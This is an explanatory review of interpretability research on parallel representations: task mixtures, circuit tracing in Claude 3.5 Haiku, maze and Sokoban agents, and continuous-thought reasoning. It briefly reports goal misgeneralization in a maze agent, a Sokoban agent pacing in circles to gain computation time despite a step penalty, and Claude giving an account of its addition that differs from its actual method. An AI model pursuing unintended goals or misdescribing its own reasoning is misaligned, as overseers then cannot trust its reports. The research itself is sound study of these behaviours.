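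For tasks, the best evidence comes from small transformers. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained them on sequences from three sources, such as three biased dice, without revealing which source produced each sequence. Each source served as a task. In the middle layers, the activations were close to weighted mixtures of three task vectors, and the weights approximately followed the correct probabilities of the three sources as evidence accumulated.

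Yan and colleagues then replaced the weights with random ones. In an experiment with three Markov chains, this brought the output much closer to the prediction that the new weights imply, reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero for identical distributions) from 0.23 to 0.06. When they assigned the weights to the wrong task vectors, the divergence was 0.14 to 0.20. These networks therefore hold a mixture of tasks and use it. Removing the task vectors' subspace eliminated the benefit of context on familiar tasks but only about 13% of it on unfamiliar ones, which a nearly perpendicular subspace handled.

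Evidence of this kind is still limited for language models. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas. The weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95, but they did not intervene on it. Dai and colleagues intervened in pretrained models that were predicting hidden Markov sequences. They found representations that drive the predictions, as well as information that can be read from earlier layers but that later computation bypasses.

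Straight-line mixtures may also be too simple a description. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that a language model's beliefs about the mean and spread of a distribution lie on curved surfaces, and that interventions following the curve have fewer side effects than straight-line steering. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) points out that a hidden Markov model generated the whole language in the original experiments, so transformers trained on ordinary text may not represent beliefs the same way.

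## Parallel routes to a sum and to a rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The networks that tracked hidden states were small, and researchers knew in advance which alternatives to look for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Nobody knew its intermediate steps beforehand. The researchers found that, on several short prompts, the model followed more than one route to its answer within a single forward pass.

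### How circuit tracing works

Dictionary learning estimates which features a vector contains, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder is a similar tool that imitates a computation. It reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. The Claude study used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For layer k,

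aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₖ = D₁ₖa₁ + D₂ₖa₂ + … + Dₖₖaₖ

where xₖ is the residual stream, aₖ lists the feature activations, and ŷₖ is the predicted output. Eₖ and Dⱼₖ are tables of trained weights. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a transcoder to map how a model produces one answer. They replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder, then add back whatever it fails to reproduce on the chosen prompt as "error nodes". They also freeze the attention patterns, so that each position draws on the others exactly as in the original run. This substitute gives the same output as the real model on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times a fixed weight.

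Suppose two features with activations 2 and 3 feed into a third, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. Their effects are 1 and −0.6, so the third feature receives 0.4 and becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. An attribution graph connects all such effects, from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. A program removes the weakest parts of the graph, and researchers group features with related meanings by hand.

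The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen groups of features in the real model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before measuring these effects.

### Adding 36 and 59

When the prompt is "36+59=", one route estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for a sum near 92. Another route works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate is enough to select 95, the one closest to 92. Ameisen and colleagues also found a route of intermediate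 precision.

The "6 + 9" feature acts like an entry in a memorized addition table. An intermediate step of this kind is necessary because a feature adds up its inputs before applying its threshold. Suppose a feature received separate contributions from the two numbers and had to respond whenever they add up to 5. If F(x, y) is its total input for x + y, then

F(1, 4) + F(2, 3) = F(1, 3) + F(2, 4)

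because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above the threshold, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. The model gets around this by first detecting particular pairs of digits, much like the logical ANDs discussed earlier, and then combining the pairs that give the same result.

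Ameisen and colleagues suppressed parts of each route in the real model.

| Features suppressed | Effect |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The last-digit route weakens, the size estimate remains, and the model answers 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | The model answers 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | The size route weakens and the last-digit route remains |
| The "6 + 9" feature group | The model spreads its probability over a range of about five numbers |

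The answer 98 would be expected if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But the same reasoning predicts 92 when the 9 is suppressed, and the model answered 91, so Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading much into the exact digits. The more important result is that each route could be disrupted while the other stayed mostly intact, which is strong evidence of parallel computation. Each route supplies a part of the answer that the other lacks, so the two do not compete.

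When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same features as before but not this procedure. They propose that the model learned from human explanations how to describe addition, while training shaped its actual method separately.

The model also reuses these features outside explicit sums. The "6 + 9" feature was active on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where predicting the publication year requires adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the feature with one for "9 + 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

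Open models also compute different properties of a sum in parallel. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B. One neuron in the units circuit responds to even results, and one in the hundreds circuit responds to results from 900 to 999. Researchers disagree about whether such components make up an orderly algorithm or a "bag of heuristics", as *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes.

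### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, before the second line began. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team had expected the model to write most of the line without considering the rhyme, then choose a suitable word at the end.

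The researchers then suppressed these features at the newline. The table gives the resulting probabilities from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, first for the end of the original line and then for 500 lines written from the start.

| Features suppressed | Ending after "His hunger was like a starving" | Last word of a newly written line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
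| "Rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| "Rabbit" and "habit" | Nothing above 7% | it 30%, nothing else above 1% |

Before the line begins, neither candidate dominates. The preference for "rabbit" in the middle column comes largely from the words already written, since "like a starving" fits "rabbit" much better than "habit". As with the mixed tasks in the previous section, each sampled word narrows the alternatives.

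The interventions also show that the "habit" features have their own influence. With "rabbit" suppressed, about a quarter of new lines ended in "habit", but almost none did when the researchers suppressed both. They did not report suppressing "habit" alone, so its influence while "rabbit" is active is less clear. About a third of the lines ended in "it" whether or not the two candidates were available, so the model evidently had other ways to finish a line.

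The candidates also affect words earlier in the line. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led to "like". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" after "His hunger was", the model continued with "a powerful habit". Suppressing both candidates and injecting "green", which doesn't rhyme, made 73% of new lines end in "green". They tried this intervention at each token in turn and measured the probability of "green" as the final word, and it worked only at the newline.

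In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word in 70% of cases. This measures how well the model follows an inserted plan, not how often it makes one. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed the plans in the others, or the model may not always plan.

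### Two steps and a shortcut

When Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers "Austin", and the attribution graph contains two routes to this answer. In one, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The other is a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin", as would be expected if the model had memorized the answer.

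The evidence for the two-step route is strong. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability. Features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople" with 93% probability, although the researchers had to activate them more strongly. As described earlier, researchers have found a similar circuit among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

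The evidence for the direct route is weaker. The Dallas features stayed active during the swap to California, but the probability of "Austin" fell to 3% or less. This suggests that the shortcut contributes little on its own. However, the test was biased against "Austin", because the researchers had pushed the Texas features to negative values, which suppresses "Austin" as well as removing support for it.

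The shortcut may also be partly an artefact of the transcoder. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied a small logical network whose true circuit was known. Because a cross-layer feature can write directly to later layers, the transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections, and the penalty for active features favoured this replacement. Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar on a prompt about Copenhagen. Transcoders trained on each layer separately showed an exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features that their cross-layer method did not show. A graph from a cross-layer transcoder can therefore make processing look less serial than it is. This is a reason for caution about Lindsey and colleagues' more general finding that almost every prompt they investigated had several routes to the answer.

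### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. These cases show that parallel routes exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how common such routes are.

The transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token. The graphs show this error as error nodes, which affect other features but are themselves unexplained. For a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

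Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't show why the model moved information between tokens, only what information it moved. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the prompt but did not show how the model had recognized 1945 as correct.

Interventions can correct some of these problems, but the substitute predicts their effects well only in nearby layers. One layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects had a similarity of about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, and the discrepancies grew in later layers. The most convincing results are therefore the changes in the model's actual answers, such as "Sacramento" and "habit", which don't depend on the graph being right in every detail.

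### Looking for plans in open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the rhyme experiment on Claude's internal activations, so later studies have used open models. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", for example, they subtracted the average activations for first lines with the "sick" rhyme from those for first lines with the "pain" rhyme, then added the difference at a single token. This changed the rhyme in nearly all the models when they added it at the last word of the first line, but in only some when they added it at the newline.

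Maar and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the second line leads toward its rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had each model complete the line. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. They conclude that implicit planning is universal and appears in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reached a more cautious conclusion about Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The paper counts a representation of a later word as planning only if it both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words before it. The 14-billion-parameter model plans in this sense over short distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it activates features for "accountant", and these help it choose "an" instead of "a".

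In couplets, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models. But when Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word of each line and let the steered model supply it, the model produced the new rhyme about equally often in lines written with and without steering, so the earlier words had not adapted to the new rhyme. In the circuits they traced, the model typically wrote most of the second line with little planning, detected that the line was about to end, and only then retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line. Changing a rhyme by steering at an early token therefore doesn't prove that the model has already chosen a word.

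Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for a plan at the newline in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word there in Gemma 2 2B made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Jacopin then ran a test that needs no transcoder, using two poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Copying the entire newline state from one poem to the other, at every layer, moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without copying.

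Jacopin interprets this as limiting where the Claude result applies, not refuting it, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) supports that reading. Its probes detected signs of a planned rhyme at the newline only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models it tested, although a probe can't show that a model uses the information.

Most of these experiments replace one rhyme with another, so they don't test whether two candidate words influence the same line. The evidence that two words can do so comes mainly from "rabbit" and "habit" in a single couplet.

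## Several goals in a maze solver and a Sokoban player

Games are an easier place than couplets to test whether a network can hold several goals at once, because researchers can move the goals around a board and see where the network goes. The two networks in this section learned to choose actions by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that adjusts a network's weights so that it earns more reward. Researchers call such a network an agent.

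Three claims about an agent's goals are easy to confuse:

- it encodes several goals, so that its activations carry information about each of them;
- several goals influence the same decision;
- it extends plans for several goals at the same time, instead of finishing one plan before it starts the next.

An agent could encode the positions of two targets but use only one position. Both targets could also affect its next step even if it has no plan to reach either.

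### The cheese and the corner

Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. For one network, they always put the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Heading for that corner always brought the mouse close to the cheese, so the reward barely distinguished between seeking the cheese and seeking the corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent still acts competently in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

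*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined this network in about 5,200 mazes that had a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted whether it would with 82.4% accuracy: from the cheese to the corner, and from the cheese to the decision square in steps and in a straight line. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. The choice between the targets therefore depends on the maze.

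The distance from the cheese to the corner had a similar effect in all thirteen networks whose training regions ranged from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 squares. Networks trained with the cheese in a 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 region never pursued it outside the corner.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The maze solver is a convolutional network, which arranges its activations in grids called channels. It applies the same weights at every position, so a place in the grid corresponds to a place in the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in total. Mini and colleagues found by inspection that 11 of these channels were active around the cheese.

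They then replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The network therefore uses these channels mostly, but not only, for the cheese's location.

A simpler edit redirected the mouse without any cheese. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one channel to +5.5, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured success with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the n moves on the direct path to the chosen square:

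(π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n)

On 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 per move when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.695, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without a detour only 2.6% of the time. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner, so the old target still influenced the mouse.

Mini and colleagues describe the goal representation as redundant and distributed. It is redundant because several channels carry the same information, and editing one of them has nearly the same effect as editing all eleven. It is distributed because no single part of the network contains all of it. Placing real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than editing all eleven channels did, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese. Redundancy uses many dimensions for one feature, which is nearly the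 opposite of superposition, where many features share a few dimensions.

The channels might encode only where the cheese is, while other parts of the network determine how strongly the mouse heads for it. Another intervention in the study fits this interpretation. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a maze, and found that subtracting it often had the same effect on the mouse as hiding the cheese.

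### Whether both targets affect one decision

Subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at decision squares. Mini and colleagues also computed a "top-right vector" by comparing each maze with a version that had an open path to the extreme top-right corner. Adding this vector made moves towards the corner more likely, but subtracting it did not make them less likely.

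The usual test for two influences is to weaken each in turn, and it therefore worked only for the cheese. Without the cheese's influence, the mouse often still heads for the corner.

Turner, who supervised the study, reports that combining the two vectors can modify the agent's goals to a limited but substantial extent. In the published example, the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector, and both effects appeared. But both changes favour the corner, so the example doesn't show how the network behaves when two goals conflict.

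A follow-up post, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, looked at the last convolutional layer, where many channels promote a direction of movement. High activity in channel 121 makes the mouse go up. When the cheese was in the training region, high activity almost always meant that the cheese was up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of the mazes with high activity, but this usually led away from the cheese. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, setting the channel to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%.

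The post proposes that many components each add weight to a move, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the larger total determines the move. If so, both targets influence the same decision. The distances that predict the mouse's choice are consistent with this account, but the experiment changed a channel for going up, not one for the corner. The evidence that the network encodes the cheese's location is therefore stronger than the evidence for how the two targets combine. None of these experiments tested for a planned route to either target.

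### A network that plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets. Unlike the maze solver's goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, placing each box is part of one larger goal, and the agent has to place all four.

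*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez et al., 2019) introduced a recurrent network for such problems, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It is "model-free", meaning its designers give it neither a simulator of the game nor a search procedure. Each layer keeps a vector for every square and updates it from the vectors of that square and its neighbours, using the same weights for every square. The version that later studies examined has three layers and runs them three times before each move, with each run called a tick. The vectors carry over from one move to the next, so the network can continue working on a plan while it acts.

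In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict from each square's vector the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Either prediction can also be "never". The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, and adding the neighbouring squares' vectors helped little. Each square's vector therefore holds the planned moves for that square. The predicted pushes usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board.

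To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector at squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route. The table gives the share of levels the agent then solved by the long route.

| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 95% | 90% | 99% |
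| Agent's own route, random vectors | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Route of a box | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Route of a box, random vectors | 32% | 31% | 4% |

In the paper's examples, the network filled in the rest of the long route itself. This is good evidence that the plans guide behaviour, although the levels were simple and the results with random vectors varied widely.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and used a more precise intervention on difficult levels. Changing a planned box move had the intended effect in 49% of cases, or 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them. For the agent's own moves, the figures were only 7% and 21%, so the planned box moves seem to matter most.

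### Extending several plans at once

Bush and colleagues decoded the plan after every tick. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and several often grew during the same tick. Some early plans sent two boxes to the same target or a box through an impassable corridor, and later ticks corrected them. These observations come from selected examples, but a study of the weights explains how the routes grow.

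In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that many of the DRC's channels each represent a direction of movement. If a channel for "push right" is active on a square, the network plans to push a box right from there. Weights between neighbouring squares extend the route in both directions.

Suppose a box is on square 1 of a straight corridor and the target is on square 7. The agent must push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. In an idealized version, the network's first update marks squares 1 and 6, the second adds 2 and 5, and the third adds 3 and 4, which completes the route. Extending the route only from the box would take six updates. Because the network applies the same weights to every square, the same three updates can also complete a route for a second box elsewhere.

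Walls produce negative activations, which stop a route. These activations can also spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can develop. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the negative activations at a wall to positive ones, and the network planned a route through the wall.

Plans also improve with time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before acting, it gained 15 extra ticks, and the decoded plans became better predictions of its later actions. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that six waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. Their agent also gained time to compute by walking in circles, despite a small penalty for every step. Making it wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.

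Another test by Bush and colleagues suggests that the plan for one box can influence a decision about another. In their levels, one box and its target are next to each other at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. If the agent starts by pushing the near box onto its target, it blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three waiting steps when it was fourteen squares long. In the examples shown, the planned path extended backward from the far end, and the first move changed once the path reached the entrance. A stronger test would be to erase the distant part of the plan and check whether the agent blocks the corridor again.

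### Two routes for the same box

A solution can include routes for several boxes, but two routes for the same box are alternatives. The 2024 study found no evidence that the network represents several alternative plans at once or compares their values, though it reported this with low confidence. The 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues did find a case in which a box could reach its target by going down then right, or right then down, and both routes were active at the first step. Within about two steps, the slightly stronger route had suppressed the other.

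The suppression comes from negative weights between channels for different directions. When the researchers removed the weights connecting "down" and "right", both routes stayed active. The network can therefore briefly hold two alternatives and has a mechanism for choosing between them.

The network tends to choose short routes because they connect first, not because it compares the routes' lengths. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly finished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one still had two, the network chose the shorter one.

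The 2025 study found similar channels and weights in four more DRCs trained from different random starting points. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network without this recurrent design. The DRC can extend several plans in one tick, but it makes only one move at a time. Sometimes it pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first. It is still unknown what determines when it switches.

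### Separate squares for separate plans

This kind of parallel planning doesn't require superposition. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied has 8 × 8 squares with 32 numbers each, or 2,048 numbers per layer. Each square has eight possible planned moves, four for a box and four for the agent, which makes only 512 in total. Moves on different squares also use different numbers, so their feature directions are perpendicular and one route doesn't interfere with another, whereas two rhymes planned at one token position share the same numbers.

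The layout also shows which box each move belongs to, because a connected chain of squares links them. The probe's "push right" label alone doesn't identify the box. The link becomes ambiguous if two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. The DRC handles such cases with separate channels for moves up to about ten steps ahead and for later ones. The later move stays in a long-term channel, where the competition between directions doesn't suppress it, and transfers to a short-term channel once the first box has passed.

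The disadvantage is that each route grows only one square with each layer's update, although many routes can grow in parallel. A route's activations also fade over long distances. On zigzag levels, which need one long route, the DRC failed when the board was larger than 15 × 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let it solve boards of up to 25 × 25.

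## Searching a graph with continuous thoughts

The Sokoban network carries its full state from one move to the next, so it can keep several unfinished routes while it acts. A language model that reasons in writing passes on much less, because each step adds only one token to the text. Since 2024, researchers have built models that pass on a whole vector instead, partly in the hope that the vector can hold several lines of reasoning at once.

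### Chain of thought as a serial channel

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Suppose it is searching for a route through a network and has to go from place 1 to either place 2 or place 3. The forward pass might give them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, but the system samples only one. If it samples 2, the text doesn't show that 3 was nearly as likely. Vectors at earlier positions may keep traces of place 3, but the new token enters the bottom layer only as "2". If place 2 is a dead end, the model has to detect this and write more steps to backtrack. It could instead write out every option, but that takes at least one token for each.

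*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of search with puzzles called ProsQA. Each puzzle lists statements of the form "Every A is a B", with made-up words for A and B, and asks which of two descriptions fits a character. To solve it, a model must follow a chain of up to six statements past many false leads. In one example, a model trained to reason in writing reached a dead end and invented a statement, "Every yumpus is a rempus", to get out of it.

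### Coconut and Soft Thinking

Hao and colleagues' alternative is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". After the question, the model stops producing tokens for a fixed number of steps. At each step, the vector from the last layer becomes the next input to the first layer:

cₖ₊₁ = F(x, c₁, …, cₖ)

Here x is the question, F is the whole network, and each c is a continuous thought. The top layer's results can reach the bottom layer without passing through a sampled token, and each thought adds another full pass through the layers. After the last thought, the model returns to generating words.

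Training starts with written solutions and replaces their steps with thoughts, beginning with the first step. The model only has to predict the remaining text, so nothing specifies what a thought should contain. The table gives the accuracy of several versions of GPT-2 on ProsQA and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Training | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 77.5% | 42.9% |
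| Answers only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Coconut's schedule, with fixed "pause" tokens as thoughts | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Coconut's schedule, with no thoughts | 95.5% | 21.6% |

On ProsQA, nearly all the improvement comes from gradually removing the written steps, since the model does almost as well with nothing fed back. On GSM8K, feeding the vector back helps, but written reasoning works better.

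To see what the thoughts contained, Hao and colleagues made the model resume writing after one or two of them and recorded the probability of each possible next concept. In one puzzle, the most probable concept after one thought was "lempus", at 0.33. After two thoughts it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which lies on a different branch. They interpret this as breadth-first search, which explores everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on. A search that kept only the most probable option could not have switched branches. But the model has access to the question at every thought, so it may have computed the second prediction from scratch instead of extending a branch it had kept.

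Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, propose a method that needs no training. If the model gives token k a probability of pₖ, and eₖ is that token's input vector, the next input is the weighted average

p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_V e_V

where V is the size of the vocabulary. They argue that one pass with this average approximates the result of trying every token and averaging the answers. The two would be equal if the network's output depended linearly on its input, but a transformer is strongly nonlinear. The approximation is therefore least reliable when the alternatives lead to very different conclusions. For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, they report that average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 83.8% to 86.3% and that reasoning became 11.6% shorter.

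### Five nodes in one vector

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that continuous thoughts can carry out a breadth-first search. Their task uses a directed graph, which is a set of nodes joined by one-way edges. Given a starting node and two candidates, the network must say which candidate it is possible to reach. In their construction, the thought after c steps is

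t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × (the sum of u_v over all nodes v in V_c)

where V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start, |V_c| is their number, and u_v is the direction for node v. The directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

Take five nodes with the edges 1→2, 1→3, 3→4 and 5→4. The search starts at node 1, and the candidates are 4 and 5.

| Thought | Nodes reached | Weights on nodes 1 to 5 |
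|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| First | 1, 2, 3 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0, 0 |
| Second | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The prompt lists each edge as a source, a target and an edge marker. The second thought comes from the first as follows:

1. The first layer's attention copies each edge's source and target into the vector at its marker.
2. The second layer compares the current thought with every source. The inner product is 0.58 for the edges that start at nodes 1 and 3, and zero for 5→4.
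3. Attention adds the targets of the matching edges, which are nodes 2, 3 and 4.
4. The MLP removes small stray weights and makes the others equal, and a final rescaling gives the vector length 1.

To answer, the network raises the scores of both candidates and picks the highest-scoring node. Node 4 scores higher because it also has a weight of 0.5 in the thought, while node 5 has none. A written chain that went to node 2 first would have had to backtrack.

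The number of continuous thoughts needed is the graph's diameter D, the length of the shortest route between the two connected nodes that are farthest apart, which is 2 here. For a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes out its steps, the best known upper bound is on the order of n² steps for n nodes. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many, and Zhu and colleagues leave the question to future work. They also cite a proof that a transformer can solve the problem without a chain of thought if its depth grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so a model with enough layers may not need continuous thoughts.

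These papers use "superposition" for any vector that holds several alternatives. In the construction, each node has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, so the thought is a mixture of alternatives that don't interfere. This requires the vector to have at least as many dimensions as there are nodes.

### What a trained two-layer network does

Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on ProsQA puzzles that take three or four steps, giving each node its own token. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with continuous thoughts and about 75% with written steps. A 12-layer network with written steps scored 83%, while guessing would give 50%.

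The trained network resembled the construction. While producing the first thought, it gave edges from reached nodes an average attention score of 2.12, summed over its attention heads, and other edges 0.04. Attention was less even in later thoughts. By the fourth, edges on the correct route averaged 2.23, compared with 0.29 for all edges from reached nodes. The network therefore seems to hold a weighted set of nodes that increasingly favours one route. This evidence comes from attention scores, and the researchers did not remove individual nodes from a thought to see what would change.

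It is surprising that the network keeps several nodes at all, because each training puzzle shows only one route. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, explain this with a simplified version of the network, in which a number μ sets how strongly a thought attends to edges from the nodes it contains. If node v has weight λ_v in one thought, its weight in the next is

β_v = λ_v + μ × (the sum of λ_u over all reached nodes u with an edge to v)

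Nodes with more incoming edges get more weight. Suppose the current thought contains three equally weighted nodes. Two edges lead from them to one new node, and one edge leads to another. The network then predicts the first new node with e^(0.58μ) times the probability of the second. This ratio is 1.8 when μ is 1 and about 320 when μ is 10, so a large μ would make the network strongly favor a node just because more edges lead to it.

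Training changes μ in proportion to the number of edges from reached nodes to the correct next node, minus the average of this count over all nodes, weighted by the probabilities the network gives them. Once the two are equal, μ stops changing, so it stays finite unless the correct node has the most such edges. In an experiment with a full two-layer network, an attention measure corresponding to μ levelled off after about 125 passes through the training data. The network could extend its search to a third and fourth thought before it had trained on more than two. Its final accuracy was 96.2%. The proof is for a simpler case, with linear attention and a first layer that already copies the edges correctly.

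### Soft tokens in pretrained models

These two-layer networks learned to use continuous thoughts from the beginning. A pretrained language model has always received one token at a time. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, compared the two situations using the logit lens. Normally, a model multiplies only its last layer's vector by the output table U to get a score for every token. The logit lens does the same with the vector h⁽ˡ⁾ from an earlier layer l:

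p⁽ˡ⁾ = softmax(U h⁽ˡ⁾)

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer, but it can miss information that isn't related to the next token.

They ran Soft Thinking on QwQ-32B and repeated every fiftieth step with only the most probable token as input. The resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with those from the soft token, where 1 means the same direction. Part of the reason is that the soft tokens were hardly mixed. Their weights had an average entropy of 0.18, equivalent to about 1.2 equally likely tokens. But when Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weight, the middle layers still processed the input much like a single token.

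In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the same model at points where its two most probable tokens led to clearly different continuations. They mixed the two tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and used the logit lens to compare the mixture with each token alone. Predictions associated with both tokens appeared in the first two or three layers. After that, predictions associated with the token weighted 0.6 took over and the others faded.

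Together these results are strong evidence that mixing tokens at the input does not make a pretrained model follow several lines of reasoning at once. Such a model may still be able to hold alternatives in other settings, since a prompt with examples of several tasks can spread its next prediction over several answers.

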